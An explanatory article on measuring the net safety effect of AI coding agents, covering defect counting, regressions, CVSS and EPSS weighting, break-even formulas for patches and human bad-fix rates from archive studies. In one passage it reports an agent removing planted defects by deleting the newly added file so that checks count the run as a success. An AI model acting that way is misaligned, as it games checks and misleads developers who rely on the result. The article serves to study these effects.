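# Measuring the net safety effect of AI coding agents, counting the defects they introduce

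## What counts as a defect introduced or removed

An AI coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a code repository (a project's files and their change history), edits it and runs programs with little step-by-step human direction. Developers use agents to build features and repair defects, which are faults in code that can make software behave wrongly, but agents also introduce defects. The net safety effect of an agent is the harm it removes minus the harm it adds, compared with what would have happened without it, so estimating it requires counting both the defects removed and the defects introduced. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports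 that 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents do so every day.

A single change can count as both a defect removed and a defect introduced. In librealsense, Intel's software library for its depth cameras, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot edited a script that tests frame rates. The script paused for a fixed number of seconds while the camera started up, and Copilot replaced the bare number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, which made the purpose of the pause clear. But Copilot never defined the constant. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so the script started normally and then stopped with an error. A maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

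Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced that case through the project's history. The case is mild because the change was housekeeping and the defect affected a test script. They also give an example from firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites. The agent Devin tried to undo an accidental change in how the code handled a cache setting, but its new code passed along a variable that the method never defined. Any program that reached that line hit an error. The bug lasted 42 days.

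### From the agent to the user

An agent starts in a working copy of the project. The developer who gave it the task can run the result there, complain and get another attempt. Once the code looks right, the agent or the developer saves it as a commit, one recorded change in the project's version history. One or more commits then go into a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people review before anyone merges it into the project. Merging puts the change into the code that everyone on the project shares, and a release packages that shared code as a version for users to install. (Small projects often skip the pull request and commit straight to the shared code.)

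Somebody can catch a defect at any of these steps. The earliest is the conversation between developer and AI tool, which usually leaves no public record. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) read 299 conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, along with 914 commits in which developers seemed to blame an AI tool for a fault. Fundamentally mistaken algorithms turned up 54 times in the conversations and only seven times in the commits, probably because few developers commit code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. A fault that never leaves the conversation wastes some time but harms no user, so it seems fair to leave it out of the count of defects introduced. Because project histories record the faults that got past the developer, they are a poor guide to how often the tool errs.

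Automated checks come next, usually through continuous integration, in which a server builds the project and runs its tests every time someone submits a change. The server often runs static analysis too, which inspects the code for suspicious patterns without running it. All of these checks should pass before a merge, but developers can bypass them, so *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) set out to measure how often they do. The checks are also a fairly weak filter. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. Taken at face value, this means a pull request with a 75% chance of acceptance would still have a 72% chance after one failure. Reviewers may have good reasons to merge some changes despite failed checks, since checks also fail for reasons unrelated to the change.

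Human reviewers have to catch the defects that tests miss, and plausible code is hard to review. One developer in Tufano and colleagues' sample, while fixing a call to a function that existed but was the wrong one for the job, blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills".

Defects that reviewers miss stay in the shared code, where a colleague, a user or an attacker may find them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. The firecrawl bug, at 42 days, would have fallen outside that window. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' bug-fix pull requests and found that faster merges and higher acceptance rates did not consistently go with better code afterwards.

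### How strongly each sign points to harm

Nobody can count defects directly. Researchers count traces of them, and the traces differ a great deal in what they are worth.

The most convincing kind of introduced defect is usually a regression, which is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) counts regressions strictly, as the number of functional tests that passed before a patch (a code change meant to repair a defect) and fail after it, and counts them separately from repairs. Because the same tests run on both versions, there is little doubt about what caused the failure. However, this measure misses regressions in behaviour that no test exercises.

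Even a definite defect may do little harm. In one commit that Tufano and colleagues inspected, Copilot correctly moved a project to a newer version of OpenSSL, the encryption library, but invented the checksum the project's script uses to verify the download. The script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it. This failure is annoying but fairly safe because it is hard to miss.

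A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. It can do more harm than most defects, but researchers apply the label to different things. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot built a database query by pasting in a table name that the user supplies, which may let an attacker insert commands. In another project, hysteria2, Copilot ran a fixed command through the system shell, which an attacker could exploit only if a later change let outside text into the command. Liu and colleagues count both as security issues and do not separate them in their totals. A CVE, the public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, is generally firmer evidence than a scanner's warning, because a person has reported a specific flaw.

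Code smells are much weaker evidence. A smell is a pattern that suggests poor quality or risk but is not a confirmed defect, such as an unused variable or an error handler that silently ignores every error. Smells make up 89.3% of the 484,366 issues that Liu and colleagues attributed to AI-authored commits. Static analysis also produces false positives. When two of the study's authors checked 99 flagged issues by hand, about 86% were genuine. *Beyond Bug Fixes* cites earlier work that links smells to more maintenance effort, and they often persist once introduced. But a total that counts each smell the same as a vulnerability means very little.

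A revert is a later commit that undoes an earlier one. Reverts are easy to count, and each one shows that somebody wanted the change removed, though people also revert sound changes when plans shift. More importantly, many faults never lead to a revert. The librealsense maintainer fixed a bug by adding a line and the firecrawl maintainer fixed one by deleting an argument, so a count of reverts would have missed both. Reverts are also rare. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared three agents with the humans working in the same projects, and no group had more than 1.6% of its commits reverted.

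### What an attempted repair can do

A patch can repair the fault completely, repair part of it, have no effect, or repair it and do new damage. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from real GitHub issues, sort patches this way with two sets of tests. One set contains tests that fail before the repair and should pass afterwards. The other contains tests that pass already and should go on passing. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies security patches along similar lines, and the two schemes match up roughly like this:

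| Outcome | Label in Jimenez and colleagues | Category in 1Password |
|---|---|---|
| Complete repair | Resolved | Complete fix, behaviour otherwise unchanged |
| Partial repair | Partially Resolved | Not fixed |
| No effect | No-Op | Not fixed |
| Repaired, with new damage | Breaking Resolved | Complete fix with erroneous changes in behaviour, or with a new vulnerability |
| Not fully repaired, with new damage | Work in Progress, Regression | Not fixed, with a new vulnerability |

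The bottom row describes a patch that repairs nothing and breaks something else. This case is easy to forget because people tend to picture a bad patch as one that fails to help. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a 2023 model, the files that needed editing, and 1,078 of its patches applied cleanly. Of these, 110 were complete repairs, 26 repaired the issue but broke something else, and 436 repaired nothing and broke something. The benchmark's headline score counts only complete repairs, so those 436 patches scored zero, as did the 471 that had no measurable effect. The proportions are out of date because Claude 2 wrote its patches without running any tests, which current agents can do, but the score fails to separate harmful patches from ineffective ones whichever model writes them.

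In security work it can be hard to tell a complete repair from a partial one. More than a third of the patches that 1Password classed as fixing the vulnerability blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. For a flaw in Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, the models often escaped certain characters in user input before it reached an unsafe expression evaluator, when the sound repair was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one. The weaker patch fails if some other input gets around it, and testing with the proof-of-concept attack given to the model cannot show whether one does.

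A patch with no effect can also do harm if people believe it worked. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found that only 24.8% of the security patches were fully correct, and that 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. The paper rates that 10.3% as the greatest deployment risk, which seems right, because a team that runs only its functional tests will close the report when they pass.

### Written, copied or exposed

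An agent may be responsible for a defect because it wrote, copied or exposed it. An agent writes a defect when the fault first appears in its own change, as with the undefined constant. It copies one when it duplicates a faulty function from elsewhere in the project, so that an old fault now needs repair in two places. It exposes one when its change lets a dormant fault do harm. Suppose a human had written the hysteria2 shell command, and an agent later fed user input into it. The agent's lines might look sound by themselves.

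Liu and colleagues run static analysis on each file before and after a commit, and count an issue as introduced if it appears only afterwards and on a line that the commit changed. This rule generally counts a copied fault in full, but it usually leaves out an existing fault that the commit exposes, because that fault sits on an old line. If an agent moves a faulty function from one file to another, the rule will probably record one issue fixed and one introduced, although the code is no better or worse. The rule is a reasonable compromise for measuring code quality, but a measure of safety ought to count exposed defects, since users were safe before the agent's change and are at risk after it.

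### Gross and net counts

Gross benefit is the number of defects found or removed, without subtracting those created, so it can be much larger than net benefit. AI-authored commits in Liu and colleagues' sample removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069 before accounting for what humans would have done without the tools. Similarly, Copilot introduced the hysteria2 shell command, and a developer later removed it in a commit made with Copilot's help. The removal adds one security repair to the gross count, but the net change is zero.

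Published results lean towards gross counts largely because of timing. A repair is visible at once because the failing test passes, the issue closes, and whoever ran the tool knows which tool made the fix. A new defect comes with no test or report and may take months to surface. Liu and colleagues found that 22.8% of the issues AI-authored commits had introduced more than nine months earlier were still in the code. One dates from December 2024, when Devin added a web request with no time limit to a search tool, so the program may hang indefinitely if the other server never answers. Liu and colleagues observe that most research measures only short-term outcomes such as task completion, acceptance rate and immediate correctness. Longer studies are expensive, and by the time the harm shows, developers have often moved on to a newer model.

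Missing labels bias the count in the same direction. Khosravani and Mockus found at least 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in public repositories up to late 2025, but searching for its bot account alone turned up only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Other agents leave no mark in the commit record. A defect from an unmarked agent commit is counted as a human error, which makes agents look safer and the human baseline look worse. Unmarked repairs are missing from the agents' record too, but the people who ran the tool to get those repairs have good reason to report them.

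## How to calculate a net effect

The simplest net figure is the number of defects removed minus the number introduced. It can be positive or negative depending on which defects are counted. In the commits that Liu and colleagues studied, AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

The count of removals needs care too. A defect is only really removed if the software still does its job afterwards. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests and set agents to work on them. The largest model, working alone, got rid of a defect by deleting a newly added file in 44 of its 125 runs, and a check that looks only for the defect would score those runs as successes. (Wynter is affiliated with the maker of a commercial checker that the study also tests, but this result comes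 from runs without the checker.)

A defect that an agent finds must also be fixed before users are safer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that AI can multiply vulnerability reports to open-source projects much faster than maintainers can check them and release fixes. If an agent reports 50 flaws and the maintainers fix five, only those five fixes make users safer.

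A net count of zero can also hide harm, since a change may fix one vulnerability and add a worse one. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of the agent pull requests it examined left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, and that group would include any such changes.

### Weighting by severity

The next step is to weight each defect by the harm it does. For vulnerabilities, the usual starting point is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9.0 and above critical. Adding up these scores can underweight critical flaws, since one at 9.8 counts for less than two medium flaws at 5.0.

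CVSS also leaves out how likely an attack is. The US National Vulnerability Database's scoring guide, *Vulnerability Metrics*, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The database's staff give a vulnerability a default score of 10.0 if it is published without any details. Scores also depend on the CVSS version. For 113 vulnerabilities in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), the average was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3.

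Evidence of exploitation is a better guide to expected harm, because attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study that found attacks on only 5% of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In December 2024 it had 1,228 entries, or 0.5% of all CVEs, but it is incomplete because it covers only flaws relevant to government and critical infrastructure. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the chance that someone will observe an attack on a given CVE in the next 30 days. But *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that 22.4% of the known exploited CVEs had no EPSS score before the exploitation became known.

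A more basic problem for a net calculation is that these sources cover only flaws somebody has already reported. A vulnerability that an agent introduced last week and nobody has noticed has no score, so whoever does the calculation has to guess a weight from similar flaws. Official scores for reported flaws are also getting scarcer. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, began analysing only some CVEs in April 2026, after submissions had risen 263% in five years (NIST, 2026).

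Weights based on expected loss can differ greatly. Suppose people lose five hours of work in total to an ordinary defect and 10,000 hours to a security breach. A vulnerability with a 5% chance of leading to a breach then has an expected loss of 500 hours. An agent that repaired 99 ordinary defects but added that one vulnerability would save 495 hours, leaving a net expected loss of five hours.

### Adding time and a comparison

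A defect generally does more harm the longer it lasts, so it makes sense to weight it by harm per day and multiply that by the number of days users are at risk. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, counts those days from the release of the flawed version until the user installs the patch.

This period can last for years. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability typically went undisclosed for 218 weeks, then took 4.4 weeks to fix, and that users got an alert 10 weeks after the fix. GitHub thought 218 weeks was probably too high, but TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* describes a separate study of 11 open-source projects that found a similar average of four years. The averages ranged from about two years for the browser Chromium to seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

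With weights and times in hand, the balance for a project over some period, such as a year, is

$$B = \sum_{i \in R} w_i t_i - \sum_{j \in I} w_j t_j$$

where:

- $B$ is the harm removed minus the harm added during the period.
- $R$ is the set of defects that anyone removed, whether a person or an agent.
- $I$ is the set of defects that anyone introduced.
- $w$ is the harm a defect does per day.
- $t$ is the number of days left in the period when the fix, or the faulty code, reaches users.

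If a defect reaches users on day 100 of the year and its fix reaches them on day 142, the formula subtracts 265 days of harm for the defect and adds back 223 for the fix. That leaves 42 days of harm, the time users had the defect.

People also fix and introduce defects without an agent's help, so the net effect of the agent, $N$, is a difference between two balances:

$$N = B_1 - B_0$$

Here $B_1$ is the balance with the agent and $B_0$ is what the balance would have been without it.

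Suppose a bug wastes two hours of users' time a day, and an agent fixes it on day 30. The agent also adds the 42-day defect, which wastes one hour a day. Then $B_1$ is 2 × 335 − 42, or 628 hours. Without the agent, a developer would have fixed the old bug on day 90 and introduced no new defects, so $B_0$ is 2 × 275, or 550 hours. The agent saved 78 hours. Comparing the number of defects at the start and end of the year would show no difference, because it falls by one either way.

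The daily rate is a simplification, because the risk from a vulnerability usually jumps when attackers learn about it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites the security firm Mandiant's figures for the average time between a patch and the first observed attack. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, five days in 2023 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025, so attacks now tend to start before the patch exists. A more careful calculation would use a higher $w$ for the days around disclosure.

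Nobody can observe $B_0$, so researchers have to estimate it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and compared each one's output before and after starting to use AI. It then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The same method could be applied to defects. If adopters introduced five more a month and their colleagues two more, the estimated effect would be three more a month. However, the developers in the study chose when to start using AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

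$B_0$ is especially uncertain for flaws that nobody else has found. Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) that a bug leads to no intrusions until attackers discover it or somebody discloses it, so removing a hidden flaw may prevent very little. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in practice different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that this was an open question. AI probably strengthens Simon's objection, because attackers can run the same models over the same code.

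### The break-even point for one repair

The decision whether to accept a single patch needs only four numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that the patch removes a harm of size $b$, and $q$ the chance that it adds a harm of size $h$. On average it removes $pb$ and adds $qh$, so its expected net benefit is $pb - qh$. The patch helps on average only if

$$pb > qh$$

This holds even if the same patch can do both, because the expected benefit and the expected harm add up. After dividing through, the condition for accepting the patch becomes $h/b < p/q$, which is often easier to use.

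Of the 1,078 Claude 2 patches that Jimenez and colleagues tested, 136 repaired the issue and at least 462 broke something, so the ratio of repairs to breakages, $p/q$, was at most about 0.29. Merging those patches without checking them would have done more good than harm only if a breakage did less than about 29% as much harm as a repair did good, which seems unlikely for most software. Rejecting the patches that failed the existing tests would have changed this result by lowering $q$.

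System administrators faced the same trade-off long before AI coding agents, when deciding how soon to install security patches. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) weighed the risk of a breach against the risk that a patch would itself break something, plus the cost of installing it. The installation cost belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, as does the cost of reviewing an agent's work. Of the 112 patches examined, vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 (18%). If a breach and a bad patch cost the same to recover from, and installation is free, patching immediately makes sense only when the chance of a breach is above 18%. If a breach costs ten times as much as a bad patch, the threshold drops to 1.8%.

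Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before applying a patch, by which time other users would have run into many of the bad ones. That was reasonable in 2002, but Mandiant's figures make waiting look dangerous now for vulnerabilities that attackers exploit.

### Rate and volume

Agents change both the quantity and quality of the code a team produces. Suppose a team used to introduce 10 defects per 100 changes and, after adopting an agent, introduces 8. If it also goes from 100 changes a month to 200, users get 16 new defects a month instead of 10, a 60% increase, even though the defect rate fell by 20%. At the new rate, the monthly total falls only if the number of changes grows by less than 25%.

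Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, at least for reverts. They estimate that by April 2026 AI use had raised monthly pull requests per developer by 80% and monthly reverts per developer by 40%, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. Pull requests had also grown longer, so reverts per line of changed code fell further, by roughly 38%. All three revert figures are correct, so a vendor could cite either of the falls and a critic could cite the rise.

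Which figure to use depends on the decision. A reviewer deciding how closely to read the next pull request needs the rate per change, though a team can lower that rate by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Rates per line are useful for comparing tools that make changes of different sizes, but padding the code lowers them. Someone deciding whether to hand a particular bug to an agent needs the rate per repair, which supplies the $p$ and $q$ of the break-even rule. For the people who depend on the software, the monthly total matters most, because they are exposed to every defect in the software, however many changes introduced them. The formula for $B$ therefore adds up harm over a period without dividing it by the number of changes, lines or repairs.

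More changes can include more repairs, which the formula also counts. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 2.6 at the same company. But He and colleagues could not tell how many fixed old defects and how many fixed new ones in AI-written code, so the whole increase can't be counted as a benefit.

### Defects that nobody has found

So far the calculation has assumed that someone can count the defects. If the available checks find only 40% of new defects, then 4 observed defects stand for about 10, because 4 divided by 0.4 is 10. False alarms push the estimate down. If 86% of the warnings are genuine, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, 4 warnings stand for 8.6 real defects. (Blaming the wrong commit for a defect is a separate error with its own correction.)

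The hard part is estimating the detection rate. One method is to plant defects and count how many the checks catch. When Wynter ran nine free static-analysis tools on the 31 planted defects, they caught 8 in total, or 26%. Those defects broke project-specific rules that general-purpose tools are unlikely to check for, so the rate for ordinary bugs may well be higher.

Another method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology and estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between two independent reviewers' findings. Say one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of 12 divided by 0.6, or 20. If both reviewers tend to notice the same easy defects, the true total is higher. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026)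 emphasises that even a perfect total doesn't measure harm, which also depends on how often people use the faulty parts of the program.

The undercount makes the agent look better than it is, because it almost entirely affects new defects. Repaired bugs have usually been reported already. Suppose an agent repairs 8 reported bugs and the checks find 4 new defects. The observed net effect is plus 4. But if the checks detect only 40% of new defects, the agent introduced 10, and the true net effect is minus 2.

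Waiting longer before counting defects helps, but defects can take a very long time to surface. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) gives an example from BookKeeper, an Apache storage project. One source file appeared free of defects at the time of releases 7 and 8, but after release 11 it was clear that both versions had contained a bug. The same researchers had found earlier that most defects in a project go unnoticed for more than 20% of its releases.

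*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) follows each merged change for only 90 days, and He and colleagues looked for follow-up fixes within 7 and 14 days. Comparing agents with humans over the same period removes some of the bias from such short follow-up, if agents' and humans' defects are found equally fast.

Other biases make an agent look worse than it is. An agent tidying up old code may remove flaws that nobody had reported, and these fixes go uncounted. A team that distrusts its agent will probably find a larger share of the agent's mistakes than of its own. For an agent working through a list of known bugs, though, these effects are likely to be smaller than the undercount of new defects.

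### Whether to use a single number

There are reasonable objections to adding these effects together. The harms fall on different people. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, while a customer whose data leaks gets no benefit from the bugs an agent fixed for somebody else. People can also disagree about how to weight the harms. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) describes a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, in which only five appeared in every system's top 100. Beattie and colleagues declined to put general values on their costs because data corruption matters far more to an online gambling house than to a server that only holds a collection of CD-ROMs.

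But a score has weights even if nobody chooses them. A plain count gives an unused variable the same weight as a critical vulnerability, and a score that includes only repairs gives every new defect a weight of zero. Anyone who merges an agent's patch has decided, at least implicitly, that the likely benefit outweighs the risk.

A sensible compromise is to report each type of harm separately, along with who bears it, and then work out which weights would change the sign of the total. Often the disputed weights don't change it. Liu and colleagues counted 22,687 security issues introduced by AI-authored commits. Their ratio of 1.5 issues introduced for each one fixed implies that about 15,000 were fixed, for a net increase of roughly 7,600. The net reduction in code smells was 7,069. The two cancel out only if a security issue is about as bad as a code smell, which hardly anyone believes. The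 balance of those commits is negative whether a security issue is ten times or a thousand times as bad, and the correctness issues make it worse. This calculation doesn't account for what human developers would have done in their place.

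## Archive studies of how often human fixes create new defects

An agent's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Developers have always introduced some defects while fixing bugs, and version histories and bug databases record many of them. Researchers have studied these archives for decades, and their estimates of how often a human fix goes wrong range from well under 1% to about 40%.

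### Finding bad fixes in project records

One way to find changes that introduced defects is to check whether a later bug fix changed the same lines. In *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, an early version of their 2005 journal article, Purushothaman and Perry applied this method to part of the software in the 5ESS telephone switch. That part had nearly two million lines of code and 72,258 records of changes to files. They wanted to test an industry expert's claim that half of all one-line changes, which developers often don't review or test, are wrong. Fewer than 4% of the one-line changes were wrong, but the rate rose with size, to nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines.

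Purushothaman and Perry also concluded that nearly 40% of bug fixes introduced at least one more bug. This looks too high, because the figure seems to come only from cases in which someone later changed the same lines, and so excludes every fix whose lines nobody changed afterwards. It is also hard to reconcile with their findings that about half of all changes involved fewer than 10 lines and that changes that small introduced bugs far less often.

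The method can overcount new defects, because a later fix may repair a fault that was there before the earlier change. Purushothaman and Perry checked some sample data and decided to ignore this possibility. The method can also undercount, because if a change breaks something elsewhere in the program, the repair will probably be on other lines.

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parallel tasks. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code is a problem, but confirming this would require knowing what share of the correct fixes such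 developers made.

How often fixes create new defects probably also depends on the state of the code. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes the software consultant Capers Jones, who put the rate at roughly 7% of all repairs, but at more than 20% in some very complex and badly structured applications.

Security fixes are easier to trace because developers often mention the CVE. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later commits that mentioned the same CVE or the identifier of the original fix. They found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one commit (coincidentally the same as the number of projects). For 242 of these, all the commits arrived within 24 hours, so Li and Paxson assumed the developers had split one fix into pieces.

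That left 440 vulnerabilities, and they examined a random 50 by hand. In 26 cases the first fix had left the vulnerability partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Four cases had both problems. Extrapolating from the sample suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete and about 5% introduced new errors. Both figures are probably too low, since developers don't always mention the earlier fix and there had been little time for problems with the newest patches to appear. With only 50 cases, sampling error alone means the 5% could easily be 3% or 7%.

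An incomplete fix typically took half a year to correct and a harmful one about a month, presumably because people notice broken behaviour sooner than a security hole that is still open.

### Regressions in Linux

Some of the best recent data comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. After each main release, maintainers copy selected bug fixes into "stable" updates for people already running that version. These updates consist mostly of fixes, so a regression in one usually comes from a bad fix.

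Wysocki (2016), in a message to other kernel developers titled *stable workflow*, cited estimates from the Linux news site LWN that 0.6% to 1.4% of the changes in stable updates to version 4.6 caused regressions, compared with 2.2% to 9.6% for version 3.14. Regressions in the older version had had more time to surface. Copying a fix into older code is also riskier, because the fix may depend on changes that the older code lacks. Leemhuis (2024) adds that the stable team has no access to the tests that the maintainers of each part of the kernel usually run.

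A developer in the mailing-list discussion *Stable trees and release time* (2018) put the rate much lower, at around 0.15%, counting only bugs found after the release that needed a later fix. *The core of the -stable debate* (Corbet, 2021) describes an update of 800 patches. Even at that rate, the chance that at least one of them causes a regression is about 70%, if patches fail independently.

Most counts of this kind rely on labels, such as the "Fixes" tag that Linux kernel developers are supposed to add to a bug fix to name the commit that introduced the bug. In LWN's *Comments on "Revisiting stable-kernel regressions"* (2020), the stable maintainer Sasha Levin pointed out that 7.3% of commits between versions 4.4 and 4.9 had such a tag, compared with 15% between 5.0 and 5.5. More diligent tagging alone could double the measured regression rate with no change in the code's reliability.

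The tags also allow a rough net count of bugs for the whole kernel, including those from new features. Corbet (2022), in *Bugs and fixes in the kernel history*, estimated that each release introduces about 1,200 to 1,400 bugs that somebody later fixes. Version 6.0 contained 2,112 fixes for bugs from earlier releases. Corbet thinks the developers may well be removing more bugs than they add, but recent releases look cleaner than they are because many of their bugs are still undiscovered. Some tags are also misleading. For example, 24 tags mark fixes to a single commit that deleted six lines, but a reader explained that these were routine follow-up edits in other parts of the kernel.

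The fix for a bad fix can also introduce a new defect. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a developer who stopped a crash on some Intel graphics chips by limiting which entries of a memory table the kernel could use. The new code failed to detect the table's size on another chip, and the fix for that caused a third regression. The driver's main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". Fixing all three regressions took 290 days.

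Xiao and colleagues found that 60 of the 1,542 regression-fixing commits in their data (3.9%) caused another regression. The true rate is probably higher, because their data came from the kernel's public bug tracker, and a developer who commented on Corbet's article said most parts of the project don't use it.

### When a fix is worse than the fault

Ed Adams argued in a 1984 study of software servicing at IBM that a bad fix can easily do more harm than the original fault if that fault almost never caused trouble. Customers could install fixes before the faults affected them (preventive service) or wait until they ran into a problem (corrective service). Adams modeled each fault as causing problems at random, at its own average rate.

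*Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) cites Adams's finding that one correction in seven is itself faulty. It also reports that around 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults effectively never caused one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that 2% of new faults each cause a failure once a month on a customer's machine and the rest never cause one. If one fix in seven adds a fault, the chance that a given fix adds a troublesome one is 1/7 × 1/50, or 1 in 350. A troublesome fault causes 12 failures a year, so each fix adds an average of 12/350 failures a year, or about one every 29 years. The customer should therefore install the fix for a fault that causes a failure every year, but not for one that would cause a failure once in 1,000 years. This is the break-even rule for a single patch, with harm measured by failure rate.

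The result depends on how quickly the vendor corrects its mistakes. If a second fix arrives after three months, the troublesome fault causes only three failures, and the average number of failures from installing the first fix falls to 3/350, or about 0.009. Leaving the 1,000-year fault in place would cause an average of 0.01 failures over ten years, so the two options are about equally good.

The vendor still has a reason to write the fix, because with 1,000 customers, a fault that affects each of them once in 1,000 years leads to about one complaint a year. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive service comes from fixing a small number of frequent faults, which people find early in a product's life. Once the software has had hundreds of months of use, the typical customer is better off waiting to see whether a newly found fault causes problems.

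Kernel developers still argue about whether to install every stable update. In the LWN comments, Theodore Ts'o described stable updates that caused more problems for users of Google's Container-Optimized OS than staying on the previous version would have. The case for installing everything is that if 2% of fixes are bad, holding back 250 fixes means missing about 245 good ones to avoid five bad ones. Adams would reply that most of the 245 bugs might never have affected the user. Settling the dispute requires knowing how often each bug causes a failure, as well as the share of fixes that are bad.

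*Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* reasonably argues that many rare errors can together produce a significant failure rate. This is a good reason to catch them before release, but it doesn't change the calculation for any single fix made later.

Adams's argument doesn't apply to vulnerabilities. Attackers trigger them on purpose, so how often a flaw causes failures in normal use is a poor measure of the value of fixing it.

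Developers must also decide whether to fix a known mistake at all. Shape of Code's *Cost effectiveness decision for fixing a known coding mistake* (2022) compares the cost of fixing the mistake now with the cost of finding and fixing it after a user reports a fault. It multiplies the later cost by the chance of a report in a given period, such as a month, divided by the chance that the faulty code disappears in that period. If those chances are 1% and 4%, fixing the mistake now is worthwhile only if it costs less than a quarter of the later cost. The formula leaves out the chance that the fix adds a new defect, which would further weaken the case for fixing.

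### Models with imperfect debugging

Software-reliability models predict how the number of faults in a program falls as developers test and repair it. The simplest ones assume that every repair works. Models with "imperfect debugging" allow a repair to fail or to add a fault, and a basic version is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -b\,(p - \beta)\,x$$

where:

- $x$ is the expected number of faults in the program at time $t$.
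- $b$ is the rate at which each fault comes to light and somebody attempts a repair.
- $p$ is the probability that the repair removes the fault.
- $\beta$ is the probability that the repair adds a new one.

Developers make $bx$ repairs per unit of time, and each lowers the number of faults by $p - \beta$ on average. The solution is an exponential decline,

$$x(t) = x_0\, e^{-b(p-\beta)t}$$

from a starting number $x_0$. Clearing all the faults takes $x_0/(p-\beta)$ repairs on average. With Li and Paxson's rates, $p$ is 0.93 and $\beta$ is 0.05, so 100 faults need about 114 repairs. If $\beta$ equals $p$, the program never improves, and if $\beta$ is larger it gets steadily worse.

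An agent could change all three parameters. Suppose it doubles $b$ but repairs faults less reliably than the humans, with $p$ at 0.8 and $\beta$ at 0.2. The rate of decline rises from 0.88$b$ to 1.2$b$, so the program gets cleaner faster. But in the process the agent adds about 33 new faults for every 100 the program started with, compared with about six for the humans.

In this model, repair is worthwhile whenever $p$ exceeds $\beta$, which seems to contradict Adams. They differ because the model gives every fault the same $b$, so a new fault is no more troublesome than the one it replaces. Some evidence contradicts that assumption. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) plots daily fixes during the run-up to 53 kernel releases. Most fixes came in the first few days, followed by a roughly exponential decline, but the fitted curve combines two exponentials.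 We would expect this if some faults surface quickly and others slowly, although developers may also spend less time on fixes as the release approaches.

### Why there is no single human rate

The archive studies count quite different things:

| Source | Software | What counts as a bad fix | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, as reported by Hatton | IBM products | The correction is itself faulty | 1 in 7 |
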